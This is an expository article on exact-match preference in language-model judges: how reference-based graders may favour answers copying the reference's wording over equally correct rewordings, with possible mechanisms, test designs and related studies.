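# Exact-match preference in language-model judges

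## What it means for a judge to prefer the reference's wording

A language-model judge is a large language model that marks answers written by other models or by students. Many judges work with a reference, an answer supplied as correct. Exact-match preference is a judge's tendency to score an answer higher when it repeats the reference's words than when it is equally correct but worded differently. Suppose the reference is "nuclear weapon" and a student writes "atomic bomb". If the two terms are interchangeable for the question, a judge without the preference gives "atomic bomb" the same mark as "nuclear weapon".

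The tendency could also appear when the judge works from a source text, such as a news article that a model has to summarise. The judge might then score sentences copied from the article above faithful paraphrases. Models differ in how closely they keep to a text's wording, so this preference could change which model scores highest.

### What a judge reads and returns

A judge is an ordinary language model with a particular prompt. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write judging as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the material under evaluation, C is the surrounding context (usually a prompt template), ⊕ joins the two, and P is the model, which generates the evaluation E as a score, a label, a choice or a sentence. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) uses a narrower notation for marking against a reference, in which the prompt contains a question x, an answer a and a reference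 r, and the judge returns a verdict such as true or false.

The judge's instructions determine how much freedom of wording an answer has. One widely reused set comes from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), the paper that introduced the factual question set SimpleQA. The judge sees the question, a "gold target" (the reference) and a "predicted answer", and grades the answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to the instructions, "only semantic meaning matters", and capitalisation, punctuation, grammar and order do not. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revised the prompt so that numerical references have an allowed range; its examples also accept "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung". *LiveNewsBench* (2026) uses much the same instructions for questions about recent news.

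*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the formats that most later work follows. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either format can include a reference answer. Pairwise comparison can require many more judgments, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. Single scores may miss small differences and tend to shift more when the judge model changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches these formats.

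The judging format affects how a preference for certain wording shows up in the results. A judge that can only answer "correct" or "incorrect" may mark both versions of an answer correct, which hides a slight preference between them. If the judge must instead choose between two answers, it will pick one even when it has almost no preference. Gu and colleagues list versions of the pairwise prompt with two options, with three (adding a tie), and with four, where the judge distinguishes a tie between good answers from a tie between bad ones.

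Prompts include references because judges make mistakes without them. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3. But judges that rely on references alone are limited by the gaps in them, as *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out.

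### The graders that judges replaced

Before judges, researchers who wanted automatic marks for short answers mostly compared strings. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset with over 100,000 questions, used two measures that became standard. Exact match gives credit only if the answer is identical to one of the references, after a small clean-up that drops punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. *PEDANTS* (2024) spells out the arithmetic:

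- precision P = shared words ÷ words in the answer
- recall R = shared words ÷ words in the reference
- F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or zero if the two share no words

If a question has several references, the answer's score is the highest it gets against any of them. With "nuclear weapon" as the only reference, the measures give the following scores.

| Answer | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
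|---|---|---|---|---|
| a nuclear weapon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| atomic bomb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nuclear bomb | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| chemical weapon | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These measures can give a wrong answer half marks and a good answer none. Their exact-match preference is built into their definitions, so we don't need an experiment to find it.

Scoring answers by their wording causes large errors in practice. On *SQuAD*, one person's answers scored against other people's reached only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, mostly because people disagreed about inessential words ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough"). In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected human ratings of model answers that had failed exact match on the same dataset, and raters considered 55% of them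 equivalent to the reference. F1 was sometimes too low and sometimes too high. It was zero for "0.5–1.4 m" against "50–140 cm", but 0.84 for "P is not equal to NP" against the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim.

### How far judges see past wording

Judges came into use partly to fix this problem, and they fix much of it. Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, had eight models answer questions from four reading-comprehension datasets in which the answer is usually a span of the passage. Two of the researchers marked 1,288 of these answers by hand. The correlation with the human marks (1 would be perfect agreement, 0 none) was 0.17 for exact match and 0.36 for token F1. Among the three judges, it was 0.85 for Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.65 for Mistral 7B. In a typical case, the reference was "EPA" and the answer was "Environmental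 Protection Agency (EPA)". Only one of the answer's four words matched the reference, which gives an F1 of 0.4, but the judge marked the answer correct.

That judge did badly on answers about people's occupations, where the correlation dropped to 0.35. The problem there was the content of the answers. When the reference was "actor", one model listed five professions. The human marker rejected that answer, but the judge accepted it.

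A correlation of 0.85 shows that the judge accepts many rewordings. It does not show whether a reworded answer is as likely to pass as a copied one, because Ho and colleagues did not pair answers that differed only in wording. The human markers also saw the reference, so any influence it had on them is part of the standard used to assess the judge. The researchers computed scores twice, once with exact matches passing automatically and once with the judge marking everything. With Qwen 2.5 72B as the judge, the two totals differed by half a percentage point or less on every dataset for seven of the eight models, so the judge seems to have passed nearly all exact matches. If so, a preference for the reference's wording in a judge of this type would show up almost entirely as strict errors, that is, correct answers marked wrong, among the reworded answers.

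*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge with an embedding metric, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. The researchers trained models to name their own fine-tuning topic and had OpenAI's o4-mini rate each guess against the true topic from 1 to 5. In an appendix, they scored the guesses again with an embedding metric rescaled to the same range. The overall results were similar, but individual scores differed. For the guess "Pythia", the title of the priestess at Delphi, against the topic "Oracle of Delphi", the judge gave 5 and the metric 2.73. For "Halo" against "Halo Effect in Marketing", the judge gave 1 and the metric 3.54. The researchers concluded that the metric tends to give higher scores to texts that share words, and that the judge is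 better at recognising equivalent concepts.

These are the most extreme disagreements from a larger set, and the guess in the "Halo" case was plainly wrong, so they are weak evidence about small differences between good answers. But embeddings have also performed poorly elsewhere. In *SEFORA* (2026), which compares pieces of feedback on student essays, overlap measures had correlations below 0.1 with human similarity ratings, and several embedding measures had correlations below 0.3. The best embedding set-up reached 0.67, but only after its designers put an explanatory phrase before each text. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that, on software-engineering tasks, embedding-based methods were the only model-based graders whose scores resembled those of conventional metrics. Results for embedding metrics are therefore a poor guide to judges that read a prompt and write a verdict.

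### A definition

Take a question q, a reference r and two equally correct answers: a copied answer c, in the reference's wording, and a reworded answer w. Let J(q, r, a) stand for the score that the judge gives answer a. Judges can return different scores on different runs, so the definition uses the expected score, written E. The wording gap for this item is

Δ = E[J(q, r, c)] − E[J(q, r, w)]

and a judge has an exact-match preference, over some set of questions, if the average of Δ is positive. With marks of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the average gap is simply a difference in pass rates. A judge that passed 99% of copied answers and 94% of their reworded partners would have a gap of five percentage points. Where the judge works from a source text, that text takes the place of r, and c borrows its phrasing.

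For pairwise comparison, the gap is the probability that the judge picks c minus the probability that it picks w. Both answers are equally correct, so the judge should call every pair a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses this principle to test for other biases, with 200 pairs that an unbiased judge should call ties. The pairs vary the length, position and formatting of the answers and the model that wrote them. Identical answers are too easy a test, because the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested always called them ties but still favoured answers padded with repetition.

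A judge with an exact-match preference favors whichever wording the reference uses. A judge might instead score "nuclear weapon" above "atomic bomb" regardless of which one is the reference, because it prefers the more common or more technical-sounding phrase. To distinguish the two preferences, a careful test uses a crossed design, in which each wording serves in turn as the reference.

The definition doesn't cover wrong answers. Giving credit to a wrong answer because it shares words with the reference is a lenient error. This error may have the same cause as exact-match preference, but a tester has to measure it separately.

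### What "equally correct" requires

The definition requires c and w to be equally correct, which is harder to ensure than it looks. Bulian and colleagues offer a workable standard, under which one answer can replace another if, given the question and its context, it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. They deliberately made the relation one-directional so that an answer better than the reference earns full credit. A test of wording needs the relation to hold in both directions, so the two answers must make the same claims at the same level of precision, and neither may omit anything relevant that the other contains.

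Whether one wording can replace another depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question asks which teachers are retiring, but rarely otherwise. The same applies to the pair in the table above, "atomic bomb" and "nuclear weapon". Either is fine if the question is about what destroyed Hiroshima. But if it is about what a modern arms treaty limits, "atomic bomb" may leave out hydrogen bombs, and a lower mark would be fair.

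Precision is a particular problem because judges treat it differently from people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering on Korean texts, a judge agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time. When they disagreed, the judge often passed generic answers that lacked a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense, and tended to mark down answers that were more specific than a concise reference. If rewording an answer added a detail, the judge could mark it down for that detail, and the tester would wrongly attribute the lower score to the wording. Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem when testing whether judges favour their own answers, because they could not easily rephrase a response in another model's style without changing its quality.

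### Strictness that somebody asked for

Some judges reject paraphrases because their instructions require it. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests what models know about Kiswahili and English for early literacy teaching. Three judges from different companies mark the short answers by majority vote. Their prompt allows variation in capitalisation, hyphens and spacing but forbids them to accept synonyms or paraphrases that are not on the list of expected answers. Because the judges must reject even valid synonyms that are not listed, the wording gap would be large whether or not they had a preference of their own.

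The policy has a rationale, since the answer to many such questions is a specific term. For one item, the answer is *ukanusho*, the Kiswahili word for the negated form of a verb, and an English description of the concept would not answer the question. But the policy makes correct marking depend entirely on the list of accepted answers. During development, Lelièvre and colleagues noticed that some items lacked valid answers when many models kept giving the same unlisted synonym, and a native-speaking reviewer later added more accepted answers to Kiswahili items. The judges also didn't always agree, even though the rule is mechanical. All three gave the same mark on 97.0% of the Kiswahili short answers but on only 92.1% of the English ones.

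Other tasks also require exact wording. A quotation has to be verbatim, a statutory definition may lose its legal effect when paraphrased, and a technical term may have no true synonym. For answers with a single canonical form, such as classification labels, the machine-learning author Raschka recommends using plain exact match and fixing any clean-up rules before looking at the model's mistakes. A program can do this with less compute than a judge and without interpreting the answer.

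Prompts at the other extreme forbid the preference. The grading prompt in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tells the judge to accept any answer with the same meaning as one of the references, even if it uses synonyms, abbreviations or alternate names. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) asks its judges to score the similarity of concepts and ideas and to ignore word choice and syntax. A positive wording gap under instructions like these is an error by the prompt's own standard and the clearest case of exact-match preference.

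Many prompts fall in the middle and ask only whether an answer "matches" the reference. A gap under such a prompt may mean that the judge favors familiar words, or that it took "matches" to mean "uses the same words", which is a defensible reading of a vague request.

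## Why a judge might reward copied wording

A positive wording gap could have several causes, and more than one could affect the same judge. One is a tendency to favour predictable text, which researchers have tested in judges, but not with a reference answer in the prompt. Another is that models easily detect repeated strings and sometimes treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning, though the evidence for this comes mostly from tasks other than judging. The gap might also come from instructions that sound literal or from reasonable caution about paraphrases, but both explanations are still conjecture.

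### Repeated text is easy to detect

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, components called attention heads draw information from earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes induction heads, which find repeats. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. This takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A have no information in common at the start. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so B carries a record of A. The induction head, in a later layer, then attends to tokens whose record matches the current A.

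Suppose a judge's prompt gives the reference "nuclear weapon", followed by an answer that repeats it. When the judge processes "nuclear" in the answer, its induction heads attend to "weapon" in the reference and correctly promote it as the next word. If the answer is "atomic bomb" instead, there is no earlier "atomic" for them to match. The judge has to recognize that the phrases are equivalent by other means, such as its general knowledge about weapons. Whenever that fails, it marks down the reworded answer but not the copied one.

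Judges do seem to go wrong when checking meaning. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember users, traced most of two judges' errors to misidentifying the core meaning of an answer. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, seldom misapplied the marking rubric but often misjudged whether two statements meant the same thing.

Searching long texts is also harder when the question shares few words with the passage that answers it. *NOLIMA* (2025) is a test that keeps these shared words to a minimum. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% on this test with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering task, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%, though the two tasks differ in other ways too. A prompt for marking a short answer is usually far shorter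 than 4,000 tokens, so the result matters most for judges that check answers against a long source text.

Models can match meanings as well as strings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name. The researchers disabled each kind in turn by replacing its activity with an average value. Disabling the concept heads made Llama-2-7B worse at producing synonyms and translations, but it could still copy. With the token heads disabled instead, it could no longer copy nonsense but still copied English words, evidently by way of their meaning. When asked to repeat a whole sentence in this condition, it paraphrased, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Results were similar for two other models and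 less clear for a fourth, Pythia-6.9B.

A judge can match a copied answer by its wording or its meaning, but it can match a reworded answer only by its meaning. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that induction heads in Llama-2-7B were most active when the surface forms matched.

The idea that detecting a repeat raises the mark is still a conjecture. Induction heads affect which token comes next, whereas a judge gives its verdict after reading the whole answer. Olsson and colleagues found causal evidence for the wider importance of these heads in small models, but mainly correlational evidence in large ones. A tester with access to a judge's internals could test the conjecture. Researchers usually find induction heads by showing a model a random sequence twice, since only copying can predict the second half. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 of them this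 way in its conventional comparison models. If string matching causes the wording gap, disabling a judge's token heads should shrink it, and disabling the concept heads should widen it.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) describes comparable interventions in judges for seven other biases, including those towards longer answers and answers labelled as the work of a prestigious model. For each bias, a direction in the judge's internal activity separated the altered answers from the originals. Moving the activity along that direction reproduced the biased scores on unaltered answers, and moving it the opposite way restored the original scores on altered ones. Moving it along random directions had about a tenth of the effect. Shared wording was not among the seven, but the same method would work on pairs of copied and reworded answers.

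### Shared words as a learned shortcut

Texts that share many words usually have similar meanings, so a model can do well in training by treating shared words as evidence that two texts mean the same thing. A judge that still did this would give a reworded answer less credit because it shares fewer words with the reference.

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, measured this habit with a number they call the HEUR score. They took pairs of texts with high lexical overlap, in half of which the shortcut gives the right answer and in half the wrong one:

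HEUR = accuracy where the shortcut works − accuracy where it fails

Some of the sentence pairs come from HANS, a test of whether one sentence implies another. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor", so relying on word overlap gives the right answer. "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors", although the words are the same. A model that relies on overlap predicts implication in both cases and gets a high HEUR score.

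After one pass through the training data, the smaller version of BERT, an early language model, was right on 97.3% of the pairs that fit the shortcut and 3.6% of those that break it, for a HEUR score of 93.7. The larger version scored 63.5. After six passes, the smaller version scored 18.5 and the larger 14.6. Accuracy on the standard validation set stayed between 83.8% and 85.8% throughout, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown the change.

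Model size helped much less in paraphrase detection, the tested task closest to comparing an answer with a reference. After six training passes, the smaller RoBERTa model scored 68.2 and the larger one scored 70.9. The best model overall was right on only 42% of the pairs that break the shortcut.

Those models are much smaller than today's judges, and they still have the weakness when researchers retrain them. In *UNMASK* (2026), the smaller BERT with standard training was right on about 9.5% of the misleading HANS pairs. Results for chat models are mixed. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on HANS pairs with several kinds of prompt. The models' accuracies give these HEUR scores, where a negative number means the model did better on the misleading pairs.

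| Model | Question only | With three examples | Question only, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.9 | −8.8 | 25.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.8 | 49.0 | −14.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 26.2 | 96.4 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 | −3.3 | −2.6 | −6.0 |

GPT-4 shows no sign of the shortcut here. With examples in the prompt, larger Llama models did worse, the opposite of what Bandel and colleagues found. However, a model that answers yes to everything also gets a HEUR score of 100, and ChatGLM3-6B did that when it had examples. The 96.4 for Llama 2 70B may reflect a similar bias towards answering yes and have little to do with overlap.

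GPT-4 had trouble judging whether one sentence implied another when the second was an unbroken stretch of the first. For example, "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" contains "the senators contacted the artists" but does not imply it. On such pairs, GPT-4 was right 95.8% of the time when the implication held and 73.5% when it did not. A judge with this weakness could give too much credit to a fragment copied from a source text.

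HANS tests whether shared words lead a model to accept a false statement, whereas exact-match preference means marking down true statements that lack shared words. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) provides closer evidence. It found that models usually drew inferences more accurately from the original sentence pairs than from paraphrased versions with less overlap. Longer sentences also went with lower accuracy, so overlap may not account for the whole difference. Judges can avoid relying on overlap in easy cases. *ListQA* (2026) describes a judge that treats "championship game" and "title game" as equivalent but rejects the year 2002 where the reference has 2000, even if the surrounding words are identical.

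A judge that scores answers by how many words they share with the reference, regardless of order, should also give credit to wrong answers that rearrange the reference's words. Its scores for correct answers should fall steadily as more of their words differ from the reference's. If the judge instead looks for repeated strings, breaking up the reference's word sequence should lower the score even when all the words stay.

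### Copied text is predictable

A language model assigns a probability to every token, given the text before it. Perplexity summarises how predictable a text is to the model. For an answer with tokens t₁ to tₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | all text before tᵢ))

and lower values mean more predictable text. Suppose that, after reading the reference "nuclear weapon", a model gives "nuclear" a probability of 0.5 and then "weapon" 0.98. The perplexity of the copied answer is about 1.4. If it gives "atomic" 0.1 and then "bomb" 0.8, the perplexity of the reworded answer is about 3.5. Induction heads contribute to this difference by raising the probability of repeated text.

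Predictability could then affect the score, because the same network computes a text's probability and generates its score. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*. They measured the rank correlation between a text's log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the whole text) and how far the judge's score exceeded the human score. The correlation would be zero for an unbiased judge. For English descriptions of structured data, it was 0.38 with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 0.17 with Llama 2 13B. For grammar corrections, it was 0.43 and 0.21. The researchers could not obtain likelihoods from GPT-3.5, so they used Llama 2's as an approximation.

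On the structured data, the correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.43 when it marked relevance and 0.26 when it marked fluency. A link between likelihood and fluency is unsurprising, since one would expect fluent text to be likely. The influence of likelihood is harder to justify for relevance, because marking relevance requires comparing the text with the input, much as marking against a reference requires comparing an answer with the reference.

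Predictability may also explain why judges favour their own answers. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models judge pairs of chatbot responses that people had already voted on. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

To find out why, the researchers calculated perplexities for the open models among their judges. Most of these models favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did, and for most it made little difference whether they had written the response themselves. Later Llama models showed the same pattern. GPT-4 was the most biased judge, but its perplexities were unavailable, so applying this explanation to it is an extrapolation. However, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found a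 similar tendency in GPT-4, which gave top marks to news summaries with lower average perplexity than those to which experts gave top marks.

The effect of perplexity on a judge's preference is moderate. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a judge compare answers in different languages and found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. Perplexity therefore accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference, and the judge still favoured some languages when perplexities were equal.

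In these studies the judge had no reference answer, so the predictable texts were those that resembled ordinary model output. A reference in the prompt makes its own wording predictable too, and the two influences can conflict. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that the fewer words a model-written summary shared with a human-written one, the more strongly judges preferred the model-written summary. If a person wrote the reference in an unusual style, a model's smooth rewording might lose points for departing from the reference but regain some of them for its familiar phrasing. A crossed design separates these influences because any general advantage of one phrase cancels out.

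Putting the answer before the reference in the prompt offers another check. Most judges process text from left to right, so in that order the reference cannot make the answer more predictable. If the gap depends on the answer's predictability, it should shrink. It need not shrink if the judge is matching strings, because the judge can still detect the repeat when it reaches the reference.

### Instructions that ask for a match

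Some prompts emphasize similarity to the reference answer. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told their judges to act as "a strict grader" and to give 1 if the response "matches the ground truth" and 0 otherwise. They added that the judge did not need to assess correctness and should go by "content alignment". A judge that follows these instructions only has to decide whether "atomic bomb" matches "nuclear weapon", not whether it answers the question, and it may take "matches" to mean identical wording.

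The judges generally gave higher marks with another version of the prompt, which used scores from 0 to 1. That version replaced "matches" with "semantic alignment", but it also allowed partial credit, which raises the average for wrong and incomplete answers. Comparing the two prompts therefore cannot show whether the word "matches" made the judges stricter.

*CIPHER* (2026), a benchmark about drawing inferences from records with private details removed, gave its judge the opposite instruction. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had to credit answers that conveyed the reference in different wording or order. Two researchers reviewed 750 of its decisions, and agreement was 0.91 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They were checking decisions the judge had already made, which may have encouraged them to agree. *CIPHER* also did not test a "match" prompt on the same answers, so the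 high agreement may be due more to the judge's ability than to its instructions.

A direct test would have the same judge score the same pairs under both kinds of instruction. If literal-sounding words in the instruction cause the gap, asking for the same meaning should raise the scores of reworded answers and barely change those of copied ones. Any gap that remains must have another cause.

### The argument from caution

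A judge might also have a good reason to favor a copy. If the reference is right, an answer that repeats it in full is right too. A rewording may change the meaning, and the judge may lack the knowledge to rule that out.

Suppose the judge's scores are its confidence that an answer is correct, and it gives a copied answer 0.99 and its reworded partner 0.92. The wording gap is 0.07. If the judge is well calibrated, about 92 of every 100 rewordings it scores at 0.92 are correct, so the lower score is a sound use of evidence. Measured by squared error against the truth (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), a score of 0.92 has an expected error of 0.0736. Raising it to 0.99 to close the gap would increase the error to 0.0785.

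This caution lowers the scores of the 92 correct answers. If two models each answer 1,000 such questions correctly, one in the references' wording and the other in its own, the judge gives the first model 990 points and the second 920. Adding questions doesn't help, because the deductions all lower scores and so don't cancel out.

Both views are right, but for different uses of the score. A score that reflects the judge's uncertainty is better for estimating how likely a single answer is to be correct, but it gives a false ranking when used to compare the two models. The wording gap compares only correct answers, so it counts the 0.07 as exact-match preference even when the judge's reasoning is sound.

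How much the judge's doubt matters depends on how it is turned into a mark. If an answer passes whenever the judge is more than 50% confident in it, both the copy and the rewording pass, but if the threshold is 95%, only the copy does. Ohi and colleagues averaged the possible marks, weighting each by the probability that the judge would give it, so even slight doubts lower the score.

Defending the judge's caution also assumes that its confidence is accurate. Yuan and colleagues found that chat models generally stated confidence well above their accuracy, so a tester should check the judge's confidence on a set of rewordings that includes wrong ones. If 99% of the rewordings it scores at 0.92 are correct, the judge is deducting more than the evidence warrants.

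If a judge scores copied wording higher only because it is uncertain that a rewording means the same thing, removing that uncertainty should remove the preference. A tester can add a note to the prompt saying that "atomic bomb" and "nuclear weapon" are interchangeable for this question. A judge that accepts the note should then score the two answers equally. The tester can also compare the judge with expert markers who see the same material without the note. If the experts are as sure of the rewording as of the copy, the judge's extra uncertainty is a weakness in its understanding, even if its scores are well calibrated.

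## What experiments so far lead one to expect

A direct test of exact-match preference would show a judge a question and its reference answer, then compare the marks it gives to two answers that state the same fact, one copied from the reference and one reworded. Searches of the preprint literature found no study that does all of this, but researchers have run many related experiments. In some, people do the grading or a search query takes the place of the reference. In others, the answers that were paraphrased did not start as copies of the reference.

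Statistics from ordinary marking cannot establish whether a judge prefers answers that match the reference's wording. *From Small to Large* (2026) tests language models on medical questions. The answers its judge accepted contained on average 71% of the reference's words, and those it rejected contained 20.8%. A judge that ignored wording could produce the same figures, because a correct answer usually has to name the same drug or disease as the reference. To separate wording from correctness, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other fixed.

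### When people mark against a reference

Researchers in machine translation faced this question before language models became judges. They often have people rate a translation by comparing it with a reference, a human translation of the same sentence, so the raters don't need to know the source language. If raters reward resemblance to the reference, a system that phrases things differently gets unfairly low scores.

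*Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) concluded that the reference strongly biases raters. *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) re-analysed the data and disagreed.

In the original experiment, 25 people rated the same 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations on how much of the meaning each expressed, using a five-point scale from "none" to "all". One group of five saw the Chinese source. The other four groups each saw a different set of English references instead. If the reference influences raters, two people with the same reference should agree more than two people with different ones. Average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.197 for pairs with the same reference and 0.163 for pairs with different references. The reported 99% confidence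 intervals, both ±0.01, did not overlap.

Ma and colleagues found that these intervals were much too narrow. The original analysis resembled a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary if someone repeated the study. A bootstrap normally draws about a thousand samples from the data, each as large as the data set, and puts every item back after drawing it. It then averages each sample and reports the range that contains, say, 99% of those averages. The original code drew only 50 samples, made them the wrong size and did not put items back. The range it reported as 99% also contained far less than 99% of the averages. Correcting this last error alone made the intervals overlap, even at the 95% level, and they still overlapped after Ma and colleagues corrected the other errors.

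They also objected to comparing only averages, so they compared the kappas of individual pairs. A pair with a shared reference differed significantly from a pair with different references in 13% of comparisons. The rate was almost the same (12%) when both pairs had a shared reference and when both had different references.

Fomicheva and Specia also noted that average ratings differed by up to 0.76 points between groups given different references. Ma and colleagues replied that people with the same reference also differed, by as much as 0.97 points within one group. This reply is weaker than it looks, because an average over five people varies less than one person's ratings do. The spreads within the four groups (0.55 to 0.97) imply a standard deviation of about 0.33 between individuals, and so about 0.15 between averages of five. Chance alone would put roughly 0.3 points between the highest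 and lowest of four group averages, less than half of what the study found. The references may therefore have shifted the ratings, but possibly because some were more accurate or detailed than others, not because of their wording.

The re-analysis does not support the claim of strong bias, but it does not show that raters were unbiased either. The difference of 0.034 in kappa is in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from chance with so few raters. Agreement was also poor in every group, which makes a modest bias hard to detect.

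Ma and colleagues then ran an experiment that is closer to a direct test. Professional translators, who saw only the source and the machine's output, corrected each output. The correction keeps the machine's wording wherever the machine was right, so it can serve as a reference worded like the output. Crowd workers rated each output against this correction and, in a separate run, against an ordinary reference, with at least 15 ratings per translation in each run. If raters penalise wording that differs from the reference, some good translations should score high against the correction and low against the ordinary reference.

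Hardly any did. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for the 100 Chinese translations and 0.854 for 70 translations from English into Spanish. BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference, correlated with the correction-based ratings at only 0.399 and 0.588. Two translations stood out, but wording didn't explain either case. In one, the reference contained a mistake. In the other, the machine translated "a straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man), while the reference had *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man).

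These correlations make it unlikely that raters penalised some reworded translations heavily and spared others, but raters could still have marked every translation down by the same amount. If every translation lost five points out of 100 when raters saw the ordinary reference, the correlation would not change. Ma and colleagues also standardised the scores, which removes differences in average score. The wording gap is such a difference, so the experiment could have missed it.

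### Judges that see the reference

The closest experiment with a language model is in Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*. The judge, an open model called Qwen 2.5 72B, marked student answers to science questions from SciEntsBank, a dataset that includes expert marks. The prompt contained the question, the reference answer and the student's answer. The researchers altered the students' answers in various ways with a software library and checked how well the judge's marks still agreed with the experts'.

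Paraphrasing an answer barely changed accuracy or raised it slightly. Typing errors, simulated scanning errors and filler words lowered it, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it most.

Changed meaning and broken grammar may explain the drop in the synonym experiment, as Deng and colleagues themselves suggest, rather than the judge's dependence on particular words. In one published example, the reference was "The motor will run", and the judge accepted a student's answer, "The motor will go on". The program changed that answer to "The alarm will go off", which the judge rightly rejected. Another substitution produced the phrase "none others them same materials". The judge rejected that answer too, though its explanation mentioned quartz, a word the answer did not contain. The synonym result is therefore weak evidence of how the judge treats equally correct answers.

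The paraphrase result is better evidence, and it counts against a strong preference. However, the unaltered answers were in the students' own words, so the experiment compared one rewording with another and included no copied answers. Accuracy also combines the judge's results on correct and wrong answers. If paraphrasing made the judge reject five more correct answers and five more wrong ones, accuracy would stay the same, although five students would lose marks because of their wording.

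Deng and colleagues also replaced whole answers with the single word "solution", and the judge gave full or partial credit in 9.6% of cases. In one case, its feedback praised the student for explaining that two cups of solution had the same mass, an explanation that came from the reference. A judge that reads the reference's content into an answer makes lenient errors. This might also raise its scores for reworded answers, which would narrow the wording gap without the judge being any better at recognizing equivalent wording.

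Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, looked at which answers judges find hard to mark. They had 17 open models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, mark answers from SciEntsBank and from Beetle, a set about electricity and electronics. The judges saw the reference and chose one of five labels. The researchers then fitted a statistical model of the kind that exam boards use:

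P(grader i marks answer j correctly) = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ + uᵢ,ₜ)

Here θᵢ is the grader's ability, bⱼ is the difficulty of marking the answer, uᵢ,ₜ is an adjustment for how well this grader does on question t, and σ converts the sum into a probability. An answer is difficult if even able graders mislabel it.

Answers that shared more words with the reference were easier to mark. The table gives correlations with difficulty, so a negative number means that higher values go with easier marking.

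| Feature of the answer | SciEntsBank | Beetle |
|---|---|---|
| Single words shared with the reference | −0.203 | −0.160 |
| Two-word sequences shared with the reference | −0.247 | −0.147 |
| Probability that the reference implies the answer | −0.300 | −0.261 |
| Number of words in the answer | −0.008 | +0.050 |

If shared wording helped judges this way, a direct test would probably find some effect, but the correlations are weak. Based on their squares, lexical overlap accounts for only about 2% to 6% of the variation in difficulty. The measure in the third row, a separate model's estimate of whether one text implies another, correlates more strongly with difficulty. Answers that share more words usually share more meaning too, so meaning could explain part of the overlap result. Cong and colleagues caution that their analysis is correlational.

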